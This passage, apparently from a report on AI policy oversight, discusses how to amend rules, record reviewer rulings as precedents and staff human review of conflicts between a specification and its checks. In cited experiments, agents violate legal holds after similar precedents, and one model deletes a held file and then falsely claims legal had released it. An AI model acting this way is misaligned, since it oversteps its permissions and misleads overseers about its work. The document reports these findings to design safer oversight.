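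Deleting a rule's text can also leave its check in place. In August 2026, OpenAI deleted guidance it considered outdated, which it had written for models without built-in reasoning. A rubric based on a deleted clause would keep failing responses for breaking a rule that no longer exists.

Some conflicts after an amendment are temporary. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that existing models don't yet fully reflect the October version. An organisation can avoid escalating these expected failures by setting a date for each new clause from which its checks apply.

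### Safeguards before an amendment takes effect

The simplest safeguard is for each check to record which clause it implements and which version of that clause its author used. When somebody edits the clause, a program can mark every dependent check as out of date until a person has looked at it. In case A, this record would show whether the checklist came from the current policy or an older one. Model Spec Evals already does part of this, because each prompt tests a particular clause. Guo and Wolfe expect to revise the prompts as the Model Spec changes.

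Published versions let outsiders check amendments too. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October text with the previous version and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. An amendment that follows a conflict can use the disputed case as a good example. The policy in case B could list the temporary log as a file an agent may delete and the database as one it may not.

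The second safeguard is regression testing, which means running the amended check on past cases and comparing the new verdicts with the old ones. Yang and colleagues say that compiled rules make such replays possible, though their experiments measure accuracy and cost, not the effects of an amendment. Each changed verdict needs an explanation, because any change the amendment was not meant to produce may reveal a mistake.

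An amendment can be right and still reverse many verdicts. If the airline accepted one "yes" for an announced batch of changes instead of requiring a separate "yes" for each, a replay of Yu and colleagues' airline transcripts would reverse the verdict on about 104 of 353 changes. The policy's owner should see that figure, and some of the affected conversations, before approving the amendment.

Past cases can't reveal every mistake. If no agent has ever tried to delete a file under `/var/lib`, the path test in case B would get a perfect result on a replay of old deletions. The people testing an amendment should add invented cases, especially ones that the old check blocked and the new one might allow. They also need to update the expected results when the text has changed, since an old ruling may have been correct only under the old wording. If the check contains a model, they should run each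 case several times.

Testing and approval take time, and the faulty check may do harm in the meantime. An engineer could apply a temporary fix with an expiry date, so that somebody must either approve a permanent amendment or let the fix lapse. In case B, a safe temporary fix would exempt only that log file.

### Whether to reopen earlier outcomes

An amendment normally applies to future cases, but the old rule or check may already have harmed people. There seems to be no published procedure for reopening such outcomes under an AI specification, so the organisation has to decide what is fair and practical.

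The argument for reopening is strongest when the text was clear and the check was wrong. If the checklist in case A had caused overcharges, the affected members would have been entitled to free bags all along. The airline could search its records for gold members who flew business class with four bags after the checklist came into use, and refund them. If it found 40 such bookings, the refunds would cost $2,000. Refunding only the member who complained would be unfair.

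If an error favoured the customer, for example because the checklist allowed five free bags instead of four, the airline could correct it for future bookings but shouldn't bill customers months later if they relied on the agent's answer. Where the text was vague, earlier outcomes were often defensible under one reading, so reopening them makes sense mainly when the harm was serious. If the airline has simply changed its policy, outcomes under the old policy were correct when they happened.

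Reopening past results takes more work when a check was used to train a model than when it was used only to score one. Evaluators can run a corrected check on saved transcripts and publish new scores. In Kirgis and colleagues' audit, the average score nearly doubled when they excluded faulty tasks, which suggests that rescoring is often worthwhile. If a model has learned from wrong rewards, its developers have to find out whether the error changed its behaviour, and they may need to train it again.

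## Recording rulings as precedent

Amendments take time to draft and test, and some rulings never lead to one. Meanwhile, similar cases keep arriving. If one reviewer lets an agent delete the temporary log in case B on Monday and a colleague blocks the same deletion on Thursday, the rule's meaning depends on who is on duty. Treating the first ruling as precedent can prevent this. It also spares reviewers from working out the same answer twice.

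In experiments, precedents have made both people and language models more accurate, but they also influence models in ways that nobody intended.

### What a record should contain

The first few entries can come straight from the case file, and the reviewer adds the rest. For case B, with invented version numbers and dates, a record could look like this:

| Entry | Case B |
|---|---|
| Facts | An agent tried to delete `/tmp/agent_cache.log`, a temporary log. No running program or installed service needed it |
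| Clause | "Do not delete critical system files", policy version 3 |
| Check | "Is the file critical to system operation?", version 5. A model answered yes |
| Decision | Allow the deletion |
| Reason | A file is critical if the operating system or an installed service needs it to start, to run or to keep its data. Nothing needed this file |
| Scope | Logs and caches in `/tmp` that nothing needs. The ruling does not cover other files in `/tmp`, or logs elsewhere |
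| Author | The policy's owner, with advice from an engineer |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the clause or the check changes |

As with checks, the version numbers let a program find every record that somebody needs to reread if the policy's owner later defines "critical". The author's role matters when someone wants to overturn the ruling, since an engineer shouldn't be able to overturn one made by the policy's owner. The expiry date makes people review the ruling even if nobody complains about it.

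Some rulings should carry a note that they aren't precedents. In Malik and colleagues' work, lawyers accepted a flagged contract after reading all of it, and their decision depended on that particular contract. A system that treated the decision as a precedent would start to accept the same clause in contracts where it does harm.

### Separating the reason from the facts

A precedent can guide later decisions as a rule or as an example. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay that compares AI models with judges, describes the rule as the holding of a case and the facts as an illustration of how the rule applies. The two are hard to separate in practice. In an example Caputo takes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, a father takes off his hat before entering a church to show his son how to behave, but the boy can't tell from the act alone which parts of it to copy.

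A program given only the fact that someone once allowed the deletion of `/tmp/agent_cache.log` is in the same position as the boy. The file was in `/tmp`, its name ended in `.log`, and nothing needed it. In Yang and colleagues' scenario, the expert generalised from the location. But the database program PostgreSQL can keep a file in `/tmp` through which other programs connect to it, and deleting that file would stop them from connecting. A precedent about location would allow this deletion, which the recorded reason rules out.

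The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work Caputo discusses, concedes that everything resembles everything else in countless ways, so an analogy needs some account of which similarities matter. The entry for the reason gives that account, and someone can find the reason by asking the reviewer which facts would have changed the ruling. Caputo describes a University of Washington team that asked legal experts which facts would change their response to a question from a mobile game company. One such fact was that many of the players were minors. The team then had a language model write variants of each case in which those facts differed, and asked members of the public to judge them. A reviewer could likewise rule on a few variants of case B, and the variant closest to case B that gets a different ruling would make a good entry under scope.

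With the relevant facts listed, a program can test whether a precedent settles a new case. Suppose a ruling allowed an action, with a set P of facts in favour and a set N of facts against. A new case has the sets P′ and N′. The ruling settles the new case if

P ⊆ P′ and N′ ⊆ N,

which means that every fact in favour is still present and no new fact counts against. If an agent may delete a log that nothing needs, it may also delete one that nothing needs and that the user asked it to remove. If the log also contains evidence for a lawsuit, the precedent no longer settles the case.

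Some of the facts are often missing. *Precedent based reasoning with incomplete information* (2024) calls a case stable if the missing facts could not change its status under the precedents. For unstable cases, it provides algorithms that identify which possibilities someone must rule out first. If nobody knows whether a service needs the log in case B, someone should find out before applying the precedent. The paper also shows how to check whether a person's proposed decision would make the stored precedents inconsistent with each other. A reviewer should see the result before signing a ruling.

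Two reviewers may also agree on a decision for different reasons. In case B, one might allow the deletion because nothing needs the file, and another because the agent created it. Sunstein considers this kind of agreement a strength of legal reasoning, because people with different values can accept the same result. It calls for caution in a library of rulings, because the two reviewers would disagree about an unneeded file that somebody else created. The record should include both reasons and limit the ruling to cases where both apply.

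### Binding and advisory precedents

A binding precedent determines the result unless the new case differs in a relevant way or someone with enough authority overrules it, while an advisory precedent is only something for the reviewer to consider. The distinction matters when a reviewer thinks an earlier ruling was wrong. Caputo quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who saw the core of precedent as the requirement that judges sometimes follow decisions they disagree with.

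*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) compared precedents with written rules, and binding precedents with advisory ones. In one task, 35 members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments. In another, 60 online workers from two groups rated the toxicity of social media posts on a scale of 1 to 5. Some participants worked from written rules or guidelines. Others saw the 15 past cases whose text was most similar to the new one and marked those that applied. The decisions in the marked cases determined the outcome, which made the precedents binding. The researchers also ran both procedures with language models, which considered one past case at a time.

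They measured accuracy by comparing the results with the real decisions or ratings of each group. The table gives the gain from precedents over written rules in percentage points:

| Group | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity raters who had seen toxic content but had not been its target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity raters who had also been its target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Reddit's Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
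| Reddit's Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit's AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

Participants who saw past cases also gave their own verdict, which didn't have to follow the cases they had marked. In the four groups where binding precedents helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on the written rules. People could apparently recognise a relevant precedent and then decide against it. The exception was AmItheAsshole, where free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than rule-based ones. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community's tolerance of ambiguous posts explains the difference, but didn't have enough data to test this.

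The results are encouraging for rules whose meaning depends heavily on unwritten practice. They are weaker evidence for an airline policy, because the researchers treated each group's actual decisions as correct, and a group's precedents reflect its unwritten habits and mistakes better than a page of rules can.

In simulations with fewer than 15 past cases, accuracy levelled off at about three cases in one group but was still rising at ten in another. Very short lists gave erratic results. A system that retrieves only the closest ruling may therefore miss the relevant one.

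A library doesn't have to make every ruling binding from the first day. Caputo mentions jurisprudence constante, a doctrine in civil law countries under which precedents gain something like binding force only after a long series of similar decisions. The arithmetic supports this idea if reviewers work independently. Suppose there are two possible decisions and each reviewer errs with probability e. If three reviewers agree, they are all wrong with probability

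e³ / (e³ + (1 − e)³).

This is about 1% at the 18% error rate estimated earlier from two audits of τ-bench. But if the second and third reviewers had read the first ruling, their agreement would be much weaker evidence. To get the benefit of a series of rulings, an organisation should therefore hide the precedent from some reviewers and compare their rulings with it afterwards.

A sensible default would be to treat the policy owner's rulings as binding within their stated scope, since the owner has the authority to decide what the rule means. Other reviewers' rulings could be advisory until a few reviewers independently reach the same ruling. Outside its stated scope, every ruling should be advisory.

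*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) describes a thought experiment in which a country's citizens write a constitution for AI models and an "AI Court" hears complaints that a system has violated it. The court publishes its rulings, and developers use them to train new models. A model could then cite the precedents behind a decision. Anyone who disagreed could argue that the new case is different or that the court decided the precedent wrongly. A company could offer its customers the same two grounds of appeal without creating a court.

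### What precedents do to a model that reads them

In many systems, a language model will read the precedents and decide a case in one step. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested how this affects its decisions. They paraphrased nine public policies, such as the refund rules of the games store Steam, and wrote 310 requests under them. They selected 65 of these requests as close calls because the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved them in some of four attempts and denied them in others.

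For each close call, they wrote six near-copies with a few details changed. Three of them deserved approval under the policy and three deserved denial. The model saw one of these sets as past cases, with every recorded decision set to "approve", every one set to "deny", or none shown. Its approval rates for the unchanged request were:

| Recorded decisions | Facts that deserve approval | Facts that deserve denial |
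|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 38.5 points in the first column and 44.9 in the second, or 41.7 on average. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the increase was 32.7 points. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. Without recorded decisions, cases that deserved approval lowered the approval rate by 26.2 points compared with cases that deserved denial.

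A model is supposed to follow a precedent that closely matches the case at hand, so the first effect is harmful only when the record is wrong. In one of the Steam examples, a customer had played a game for three hours, one hour over the limit for a guaranteed refund, but an update had removed a mode that the store page advertised. With no past cases, DeepSeek approved the refund in one of six attempts. With three near-copies wrongly marked "approve", it approved the refund in all six, and in one of them it cited the "similar past cases" as support. One of those cases concerned in-game currency, which the policy clearly excludes from refunds. The model accurately reported its source but evidently hadn't checked it against the policy.

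The effect of the facts is a problem even when the library has no errors. DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the requests when it saw no past cases, but only 44.1% when it saw three correctly recorded approvals. Adding such approvals to make the system more generous could therefore make it stricter.

Comparison with stronger requests may help the model identify what a request lacks, or strong cases may simply raise its standard. Yao and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. They asked three people to judge 40 of the requests and found that the facts lowered the model's approvals by about 25 points where the people would approve and 23 where they would deny. The estimates are imprecise, but the effect doesn't look like a correction towards the right answer.

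When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, switching their decisions moved approvals by only 9.0 points, compared with 42.7 points in the same run when they were near-copies of the request itself. The facts of the past cases still lowered approvals by 22.3 points. A model may therefore get little guidance from the decision in a loosely related precedent, while the precedent's facts still push the model in the opposite direction. This is a good reason to show a model only rulings whose scope covers the new case.

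Clear cases seem safer than close calls. On requests that were mostly clear, switching the decisions on near-copies of another request moved approvals by 4.0 points, which narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for a finding. But clear cases rarely need a precedent, and rulings on conflicts will mostly concern close calls. The experiment used past cases written to have clear answers, and nobody appears to have measured how a library of close calls would affect a model.

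### Checking stored rulings

Yao and colleagues also tried to protect the model from wrong records. They built a library of 468 past cases under invented policies and reversed 25% of the recorded decisions at random. Before DeepSeek saw a past case, a second model call decided it again from its facts, and the new decision replaced the stored one.

The researchers had planned to count the method as a success if it reduced the influence of wrong decisions by at least 70%. The four versions they tried reduced it by 31% to 50%, and each of those estimates was too uncertain to rule out no reduction. The planned measure also counted errors the second model introduced. In an unplanned analysis, they measured only how far the reversed records pulled decisions away from those made with a correct library. That pull fell from 18.3 points to 5.9 or less. When they reversed the records the system was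 most likely to retrieve, it fell from 40.2 points to between 4.9 and 9.8.

Two remedies that needed fewer resources did worse. Telling DeepSeek to work out each past decision for itself reduced the effect of random errors to 10.8 points but hardly changed the effect of targeted ones. Taking a majority of four decisions didn't help, presumably because all four were based on the same wrong records.

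Automatic replacement is also a poor fit for human rulings. In case B, the reviewer decided what "critical" means because the policy didn't say. A model that decides the case again from the policy alone has to guess, and its guess would replace the decision that the record exists to preserve. It would be better to send the record back to a person when the model's ruling differs from the recorded one. This would probably catch wrong rulings on clear text without losing sound rulings on vague text.

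### A model's own decisions as precedents

A model can also treat its own earlier decisions as precedents, without any library. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, tested 13 openly available models, all small enough to run on one graphics processor. Each model handled a queue of ten requests, such as deleting old files. The seventh request concerned a restricted item, for example a file under an active legal hold. The third concerned an ordinary file in half of the queues, and in the rest a file like the seventh whose hold had been lifted, so deleting it was correct.

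Every model released the restricted item more often after the similar one, although the increase was not statistically significant for two of them. In the worst case, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the share of episodes without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1%. For Qwen3.5-9B, it fell from 99.5% to 76.6%. Most of the models questioned described the restricted item as allowed when they were about to release it. They seem to have carried over the earlier decision without checking whether the hold still applied.

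This experiment concerns a model's own decisions within one session, not a library of human rulings. When Tian and colleagues rewrote the history so that somebody else had handled the earlier item, the effect disappeared in six of seven models, so human rulings might cause less of this confusion. But the remedy didn't carry over to new kinds of task, and the evidence is too mixed to rely on.

Some of the findings still apply to the design of a record. Stating each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. A precedent that allowed a file to be deleted because its hold had been lifted should therefore name the hold as the deciding fact, and the system should state whether the new file is on hold before the model sees the precedent. Tian and colleagues also trained eleven of the models on queues that paired a restricted item with a similar one that was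 correctly released. Afterwards, at least 99.9% of episodes were free of violations. Training is different from reading a record, but the result strengthens the case for storing each ruling with a similar case that had the opposite outcome.

Stored refusals could also solve a problem that this experiment exposed. When a refused request was repeated in up to ten new sessions, the most affected model, which had no memory of the earlier refusals, eventually released the restricted item in about three-quarters of the test cases. A binding precedent would give every new session the same answer.

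### How a library drifts and spreads errors

A library of precedents is a third version of the rule, alongside the text and the check. It can conflict with either, and its rulings can conflict with each other. One hundred rulings on a single clause form 4,950 pairs, too many for people to compare by hand. If a model grader retrieves precedents, every new ruling changes how the check behaves without anyone editing it. The organisation should therefore run the same regression tests on a new binding precedent as on an amendment.

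Drift can happen without an obviously bad ruling. Suppose a reviewer allows the deletion of a temporary log. Later rulings allow the deletion of an old cache because it resembles the log, an unused installation file because it resembles the cache, and an old database backup because it resembles the installation file. Each step looks small, but the first reviewer would never have called the backup unimportant. To prevent this, reviewers should compare a new case with the reason in the original ruling, not with the most recent case that cited it.

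Errors spread faster if the system saves its own decisions as precedents. In the experiment on the nine public policies, three recorded decisions together moved approvals by 41.7 points, or about 14 points each if their effects simply add up. If the system retrieves each record for m later close calls, one wrong record causes about r = 0.14m further wrong decisions. Each of these enters the library and causes more, so the expected total is

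r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r), as long as r is less than 1.

With m = 4, one wrong record leads to about 1.3 further errors, compared with 0.6 if the system saves only human rulings. If m is greater than 7, the total grows without limit. People would eventually notice the errors, and the assumption that effects add up is crude, but these estimates are still a strong argument for admitting only human rulings to the library.

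An incident in Tian and colleagues' experiment also supports this restriction. One of the models deleted a file that was still on hold, then reported that the legal department had released the files with hold tags. If a system turned such reports into precedents, the library would contain a violation with a false but convincing reason attached.

### Overruling a precedent

A reviewer who dislikes a binding precedent can first ask whether the new case differs from it in a way that matters to the recorded reason. If it does, the precedent doesn't apply and can stay in force. Lawyers call this distinguishing the precedent. If there is no such difference, the remaining options are to follow the precedent or overrule it.

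Overruling makes sense when the reviewer misunderstood the facts or the text, when circumstances have changed, or when the ruling produces results that the policy's owner doesn't want. It shouldn't happen just because the next reviewer would have decided differently, since the library would then no longer keep decisions consistent. Courts also argue about where to draw this line. Caputo cites the US Supreme Court's 2022 *Dobbs* decision, which described adherence to precedent as a "norm but not an inexorable command", while the dissenting judges accused the majority of abandoning the principle.

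Only the person who made a ruling, or someone with more authority over the rule, should be able to overturn that ruling. When two rulings conflict, a program can usually determine which prevails by comparing their dates and the roles of the people who made them. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) shows how to include time and the hierarchy of courts in a formal model of how precedents constrain later decisions.

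Suppose a reviewer has ruled that the airline's agent needs a separate "yes" for every booking change, and the policy's owner later decides that one "yes" covers an announced list. The overruling takes four steps:

1. The owner writes a new ruling that names the old one and explains what was wrong with it.
2. A program removes the old ruling from the set that models and reviewers can retrieve, but keeps it in an archive.
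3. Someone looks for other precedents that relied on the old ruling and decides whether they still stand.
4. Someone looks for past decisions that cited it, in case any of them need reopening.

Marking an old ruling as overruled isn't enough, because the ruling could still affect new cases if a model can read it. Yao and colleagues found that the facts of past cases influence a model even without a recorded decision.

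A precedent is much harder to overrule once a model has been trained on it, because deleting the record doesn't remove what the model has learned. Abiri points out that developers can't constantly retrain deployed models. They should therefore train only on rulings that are unlikely to change, and let the system look up newer ones while it runs.

### Retiring settled rulings

Most precedents should eventually move from the library into the policy itself. Once several reviewers have decided similar cases the same way for the same reason, the policy's owner knows what the rule means and can write it into the text and the check. Customers and staff can then learn the answer from the policy without searching through old cases.

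After the amendment takes effect, the organisation should retire the rulings behind it. In case B, the ruling on the temporary log would add nothing once the policy defined "critical". If the ruling stayed active and somebody later changed the definition, the old definition could remain in force through a forgotten precedent that conflicts with the new text.

Retired rulings are still useful as test cases. A program can run the amended check on the temporary log and confirm that the check allows the deletion. The model that decides new cases never reads the record.

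If nobody has dealt with the ruling in case B by the time its record expires, the policy's owner then decides whether to renew it, write it into the rule or let it lapse. A ruling that no later case has cited can usually lapse, since a question that rarely comes up doesn't justify a longer policy. If new rulings on a clause keep accumulating and the owner keeps renewing them, the clause probably needs to be reworded.

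## How many cases reviewers can handle

An organisation that sends every conflict to a person needs enough reviewers to rule on them all. Suppose, for illustration, that an airline's check examines 20,000 booking changes a day and 200 of them (1%) are conflicts. If each ruling takes six minutes and a reviewer has six productive hours a day, one reviewer can decide 60 cases a day, so the airline needs four reviewers.

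The result depends heavily on the 1% disagreement rate. At the 9.5% rate from the earlier example of independent errors, the airline would have 1,900 conflicts a day and need 32 reviewers. False alarms can add more work. If the airline's method of finding conflicts wrongly flagged 6% of sound cases, as SpecGuard did with coding tasks, the 19,800 sound cases at the 1% rate would produce nearly 1,200 false alarms a day. Dismissing them would take more than three reviewers' time, even at one minute each.

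No organisation appears to have published how many people review conflicts over an AI specification, how long reviews take or how many cases are waiting. The closest setting with published figures is content moderation, where people reconsider decisions made under a platform's written rules. Some of these figures exist because EU law requires online services to publish moderation data at least once a year, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

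*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer a month. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users have contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures, while independent dispute bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases.

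Demand can also grow quickly. Appeals Centre Europe, one of those independent bodies, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025. More than 3,300 were within its scope, and the newspaper Dawn reported about 1,500 decisions. In the year to March 2026, the centre received over 24,000 disputes, and its monthly intake of eligible cases rose ninefold. A ninefold rise at the airline would mean 1,800 conflicts a day and require 30 reviewers. The comparison is limited because users bring these disputes themselves, and no customer would appeal against a check that was too lenient.

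### Ruling on the faulty pair

The airline can avoid much of this work by grouping cases that share a cause. Suppose the 200 conflicts come from only 15 faulty pairs, each consisting of a clause and the check that implements it. A ruling on a pair takes longer than a ruling on a case, say 40 minutes, because the reviewer has to diagnose the fault and state how far the ruling extends. Fifteen such rulings take 10 hours, or less than two reviewer-days, compared with 20 hours for ruling on the 200 cases separately.

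Correcting the 15 pairs saves the airline more time after the first day, because they stop producing conflicts, whereas a team that rules case by case has another 20 hours of work the next day. On the first day alone, a 40-minute ruling saves time only if the pair has produced at least seven conflicts. A pair with one or two conflicts may still be worth reviewing for longer if its fault is likely to recur.

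Courts group cases for similar reasons. The Court of Justice of the European Union reports that its two courts closed 1,898 cases in 2025, counting a series of 404 essentially identical joined cases as one.

The airline's cases may be less alike than they look. Suppose a check requires a "yes" before a booking change and has blocked 40 changes. Most customers wrote something like "Yes, go ahead", but four wrote "OK, but what would the bags cost?" All 40 cases involve the same clause, check and pair of verdicts, but only the first kind of reply is consent. A reviewer who reads five of the 40 at random has a 57% chance of seeing none of the four, and may then write a ruling that approves all 40.

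Reading more cases would help, but testing every case in the group for the facts that decide the ruling is better, as with a precedent. Here the deciding fact is that the customer agreed without asking for anything further. Reviewers remove any case that lacks this fact and review it individually. Cases where the check was too strict should also be grouped separately from cases where it was too lenient, since one correction is unlikely to fix both.

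### Why queues lengthen near full capacity

If the airline reviews case by case, its four reviewers can decide 240 cases a day, 40 more than the 200 that arrive. When one of them is ill, the other three decide 180 and the backlog grows by 20 a day. After a five-day absence, 100 cases are waiting, and the full team needs two and a half days to clear them.

Queues also form when everybody is at work, because cases arrive unevenly. Queueing theory has a simple formula for one reviewer who takes cases in order, when cases arrive at random and review times vary randomly around their average:

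mean time in system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate).

The time in the system runs from a case's arrival to its ruling. For a reviewer who can decide 10 cases an hour, the formula gives:

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time busy | Mean time until a ruling | Mean number of open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 99 |

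Raising arrivals from 8 to 9.5 an hour, an increase of less than a fifth, quadruples the delay. The reviewer can't save up idle time, so they have to clear each burst of cases with the spare capacity that follows it. With 8 arrivals an hour, a reviewer who can handle 10 reduces a backlog by two cases an hour, so a backlog of ten takes about five hours to clear. With 9.5, the backlog shrinks by only half a case an hour and takes about 20 hours. If arrivals exceed 10 an hour, the backlog grows indefinitely. These are working hours, so a ten-hour delay is nearly two days for someone with six productive hours a day.

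A team can shorten its delays by sharing one queue. If the 200 cases arrive during the six working hours and the airline splits them into four separate queues, the average time until a ruling is 36 minutes. With a shared queue, the average falls to about 12 minutes, according to the corresponding formula for four reviewers, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has cases waiting. Lykouris and Weng also advise against a separate queue for every type of post, and suggest pooling posts that take similar amounts of time to review.

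An organisation that staffs only for its average intake will struggle to clear a backlog. The Boards of Appeal at the European Patent Office (EPO) had 4,208 technical cases older than two years in 2020, according to the blog Just Patent Law (2026). In 2025 they received 1,477 cases and settled 2,646, or about 1.8 for each new one. At the end of that year, 2,220 cases were pending, 234 of them older than two years, according to the boards' *Annual reports*. Patent appeals take much longer than rulings on a booking, but intake, capacity and backlog are related in the same way.

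### Choosing which conflicts a person sees

When there are more conflicts than reviewers can handle, somebody has to decide which go first. The obvious choice is the conflicts with the highest stakes, but the loss in a single case is a poor guide. A better measure is the loss that a minute of review would prevent, as in these invented examples:

| Faulty pair | Cases per day | Loss if the interim outcome is wrong | Chance that it is wrong | Minutes to rule | Daily loss avoided per minute of review |
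|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free bags for gold members | 8 | $50 | 0.5 | 10 | $20 |
| Refunds for cancelled flights | 1 | $600 | 0.3 | 60 | $3 |
| What counts as a "yes" | 40 | $5 | 0.3 | 40 | $1.50 |

The refund has the largest loss per case, but the bags come first because the fault is common and quick to diagnose. The calculation assumes that the reviewer always rules correctly. It also works only for losses that money can compensate for, so an action that could cause serious and permanent harm should come first whatever its score.

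A program could rank cases by risk, but it may rank the hard ones badly. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested this on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting a folder or deploying software. Fixed rules scored the clear ones, and a Claude Haiku model scored the rest from 0 to 100. To stop every dangerous action, the system had to escalate nearly all the safe ones too. Turan was the only person who labelled the actions. Turan also chose mostly difficult ones, so the scores would probably be more useful on ordinary traffic.

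Reviewers could instead concentrate on the cases where the software is least certain. This catches cases where a model grader's verdicts are inconsistent, but it misses errors made with high confidence. If the airline had coded case A's three-bag limit as a plain comparison of numbers, the program would make the same error every time and report no uncertainty.

Even a model's confidence scores can mislead. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), a language model answered each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as its confidence. On a set of medical exam questions, the share had almost no relation to accuracy below full agreement. When all 20 answers agreed, the two main models tested were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A system that trusted the scores as given incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best system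 that learned from expert answers how far to trust them.

The same paper shows how the cut-off for review should move with the queue. Let h be the chance that the model's answer is right, C the cost of a wrong answer, and M(b) the cost of sending one more case to the experts when b cases are already waiting. M(b) includes the extra delay for later cases. The best policy sends a case to the experts if

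C·(1 − h) > M(b).

As the backlog grows, M(b) rises, and the system accepts less reliable answers without review. In the main experiments, a question arrived every round, but the experts could complete a review in only 35% of rounds, so most questions had to go unreviewed. Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, which makes review look more valuable than it is.

Lykouris and Weng reach a similar rule for content moderation and criticise platforms that use fixed cut-offs. A fixed cut-off sends reviewers more posts than they can read on a busy day, and on a quiet day it leaves them idle while the software makes mistakes they could have caught. They also warn against judging a category of posts only by whether its average harm is borderline, because a category that is usually harmless but occasionally dreadful may need more human attention than one that is always slightly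 objectionable.

However an organisation ranks cases for review, it learns nothing about the ones it leaves out. If a model grader looks reliable on a certain type of case, reviewers stop seeing that type and can't find out if the grader is actually unreliable there. In the experiments by Saketos and colleagues, a version that relied on its current estimates had this problem. Their own method assumes the grader is unreliable at any confidence level with few expert answers, so it keeps sending those cases to experts until it has enough evidence.

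The airline can guard against ranking mistakes by reserving part of the reviewers' time for a random sample of the cases they would otherwise not see. If one reviewer spends six of 60 daily slots this way, the sample reaches 60 cases in ten working days. If none of them is wrong, the airline can be 95% confident that the error rate among the unreviewed cases is below 5%. If one or two are wrong, the ranking needs attention.

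### Sending each case to the right reviewer

Reviewers have different strengths, so a team can decide more cases correctly without working longer if each case goes to someone suited to it. Researchers working on "learning to defer" study how software can choose between deciding a case itself and passing it to a person. Much of this work ignores how many cases a person can take, so the software could send every case to the best expert.

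Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, dealt with this problem in fraud detection. Their system, DeCCaF, has three parts:

1. A classifier estimates the chance that an application for a bank account is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates, for each analyst, the chance that this person would judge the application correctly. It needs only one analyst's past decision per application, which is what a company normally has on record.
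3. A solver takes a whole batch of applications and divides them between the classifier and the analysts to get the most correct decisions, weighted by the cost of mistakes, within each person's limit.

The limits apply to each batch because people work in days. An analyst who is free next week can't help with today's cases.

The researchers tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of artificial applications modelled on real ones. A screening model flagged suspicious applications, and the classifier and nine simulated analysts shared these in roughly equal parts. In the main version, a missed fraud cost about 18 times as much as a false alarm. The table gives the average cost per 100 flagged applications, where one missed fraud costs 1:

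| Who decides | Screen flags 5% of legitimate applications | Screen flags 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: reject every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| An earlier deferral method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced costs by an average of 8.4% across six combinations of screening and costs. It was significantly better than the alternatives in five of the six. In the other, where a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm, it did no better than random assignment. The gains are worth having, but in their table, assigning cases to analysts at random achieved about half of the improvement over the classifier alone.

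The results may not carry over well to conflicts between a rule and its check. The simulated analysts followed formulas, and every application had a correct answer, while a dispute over a vague rule may not have one. DeCCaF also learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst, which would take a reviewer who rules on nine faulty pairs a day well over a year to make. A small team would do better to start with a simple routing rule, such as sending disputes about wording to a policy specialist and suspected transcription errors to an engineer.

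More recent work lets the software learn who is good at what during normal operation. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best assignment gives case x to the reviewer a with the highest value of

μₐ(x) − λₐ,

where μₐ(x) is the chance that the reviewer gets the case right and λₐ is a price for using some of that person's limited time. Suppose a policy specialist is right on 90% of wording disputes and an engineer on 70%, while on copying errors the figures are 95% and 93%. If the specialist's time carries a price of 10 percentage points and the engineer's is free, the wording disputes still go to the specialist, but the copying errors go to the engineer. The software estimates the price by raising it whenever someone has had more than their planned share.

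In tests with classifiers, language models and a human annotator, this kind of assignment made fewer errors than random assignment at every split of the work shown. Assigning tasks in batches of 100 improved the results slightly, but very large batches did worse because the software learned too late. Wu and colleagues assume that the correct answer is available immediately and say that real assignments may be more complex than their tests. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also accounts for how much work a person has already done and sets lower and upper limits on the workload.

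### Whether rationing brings back automatic precedence

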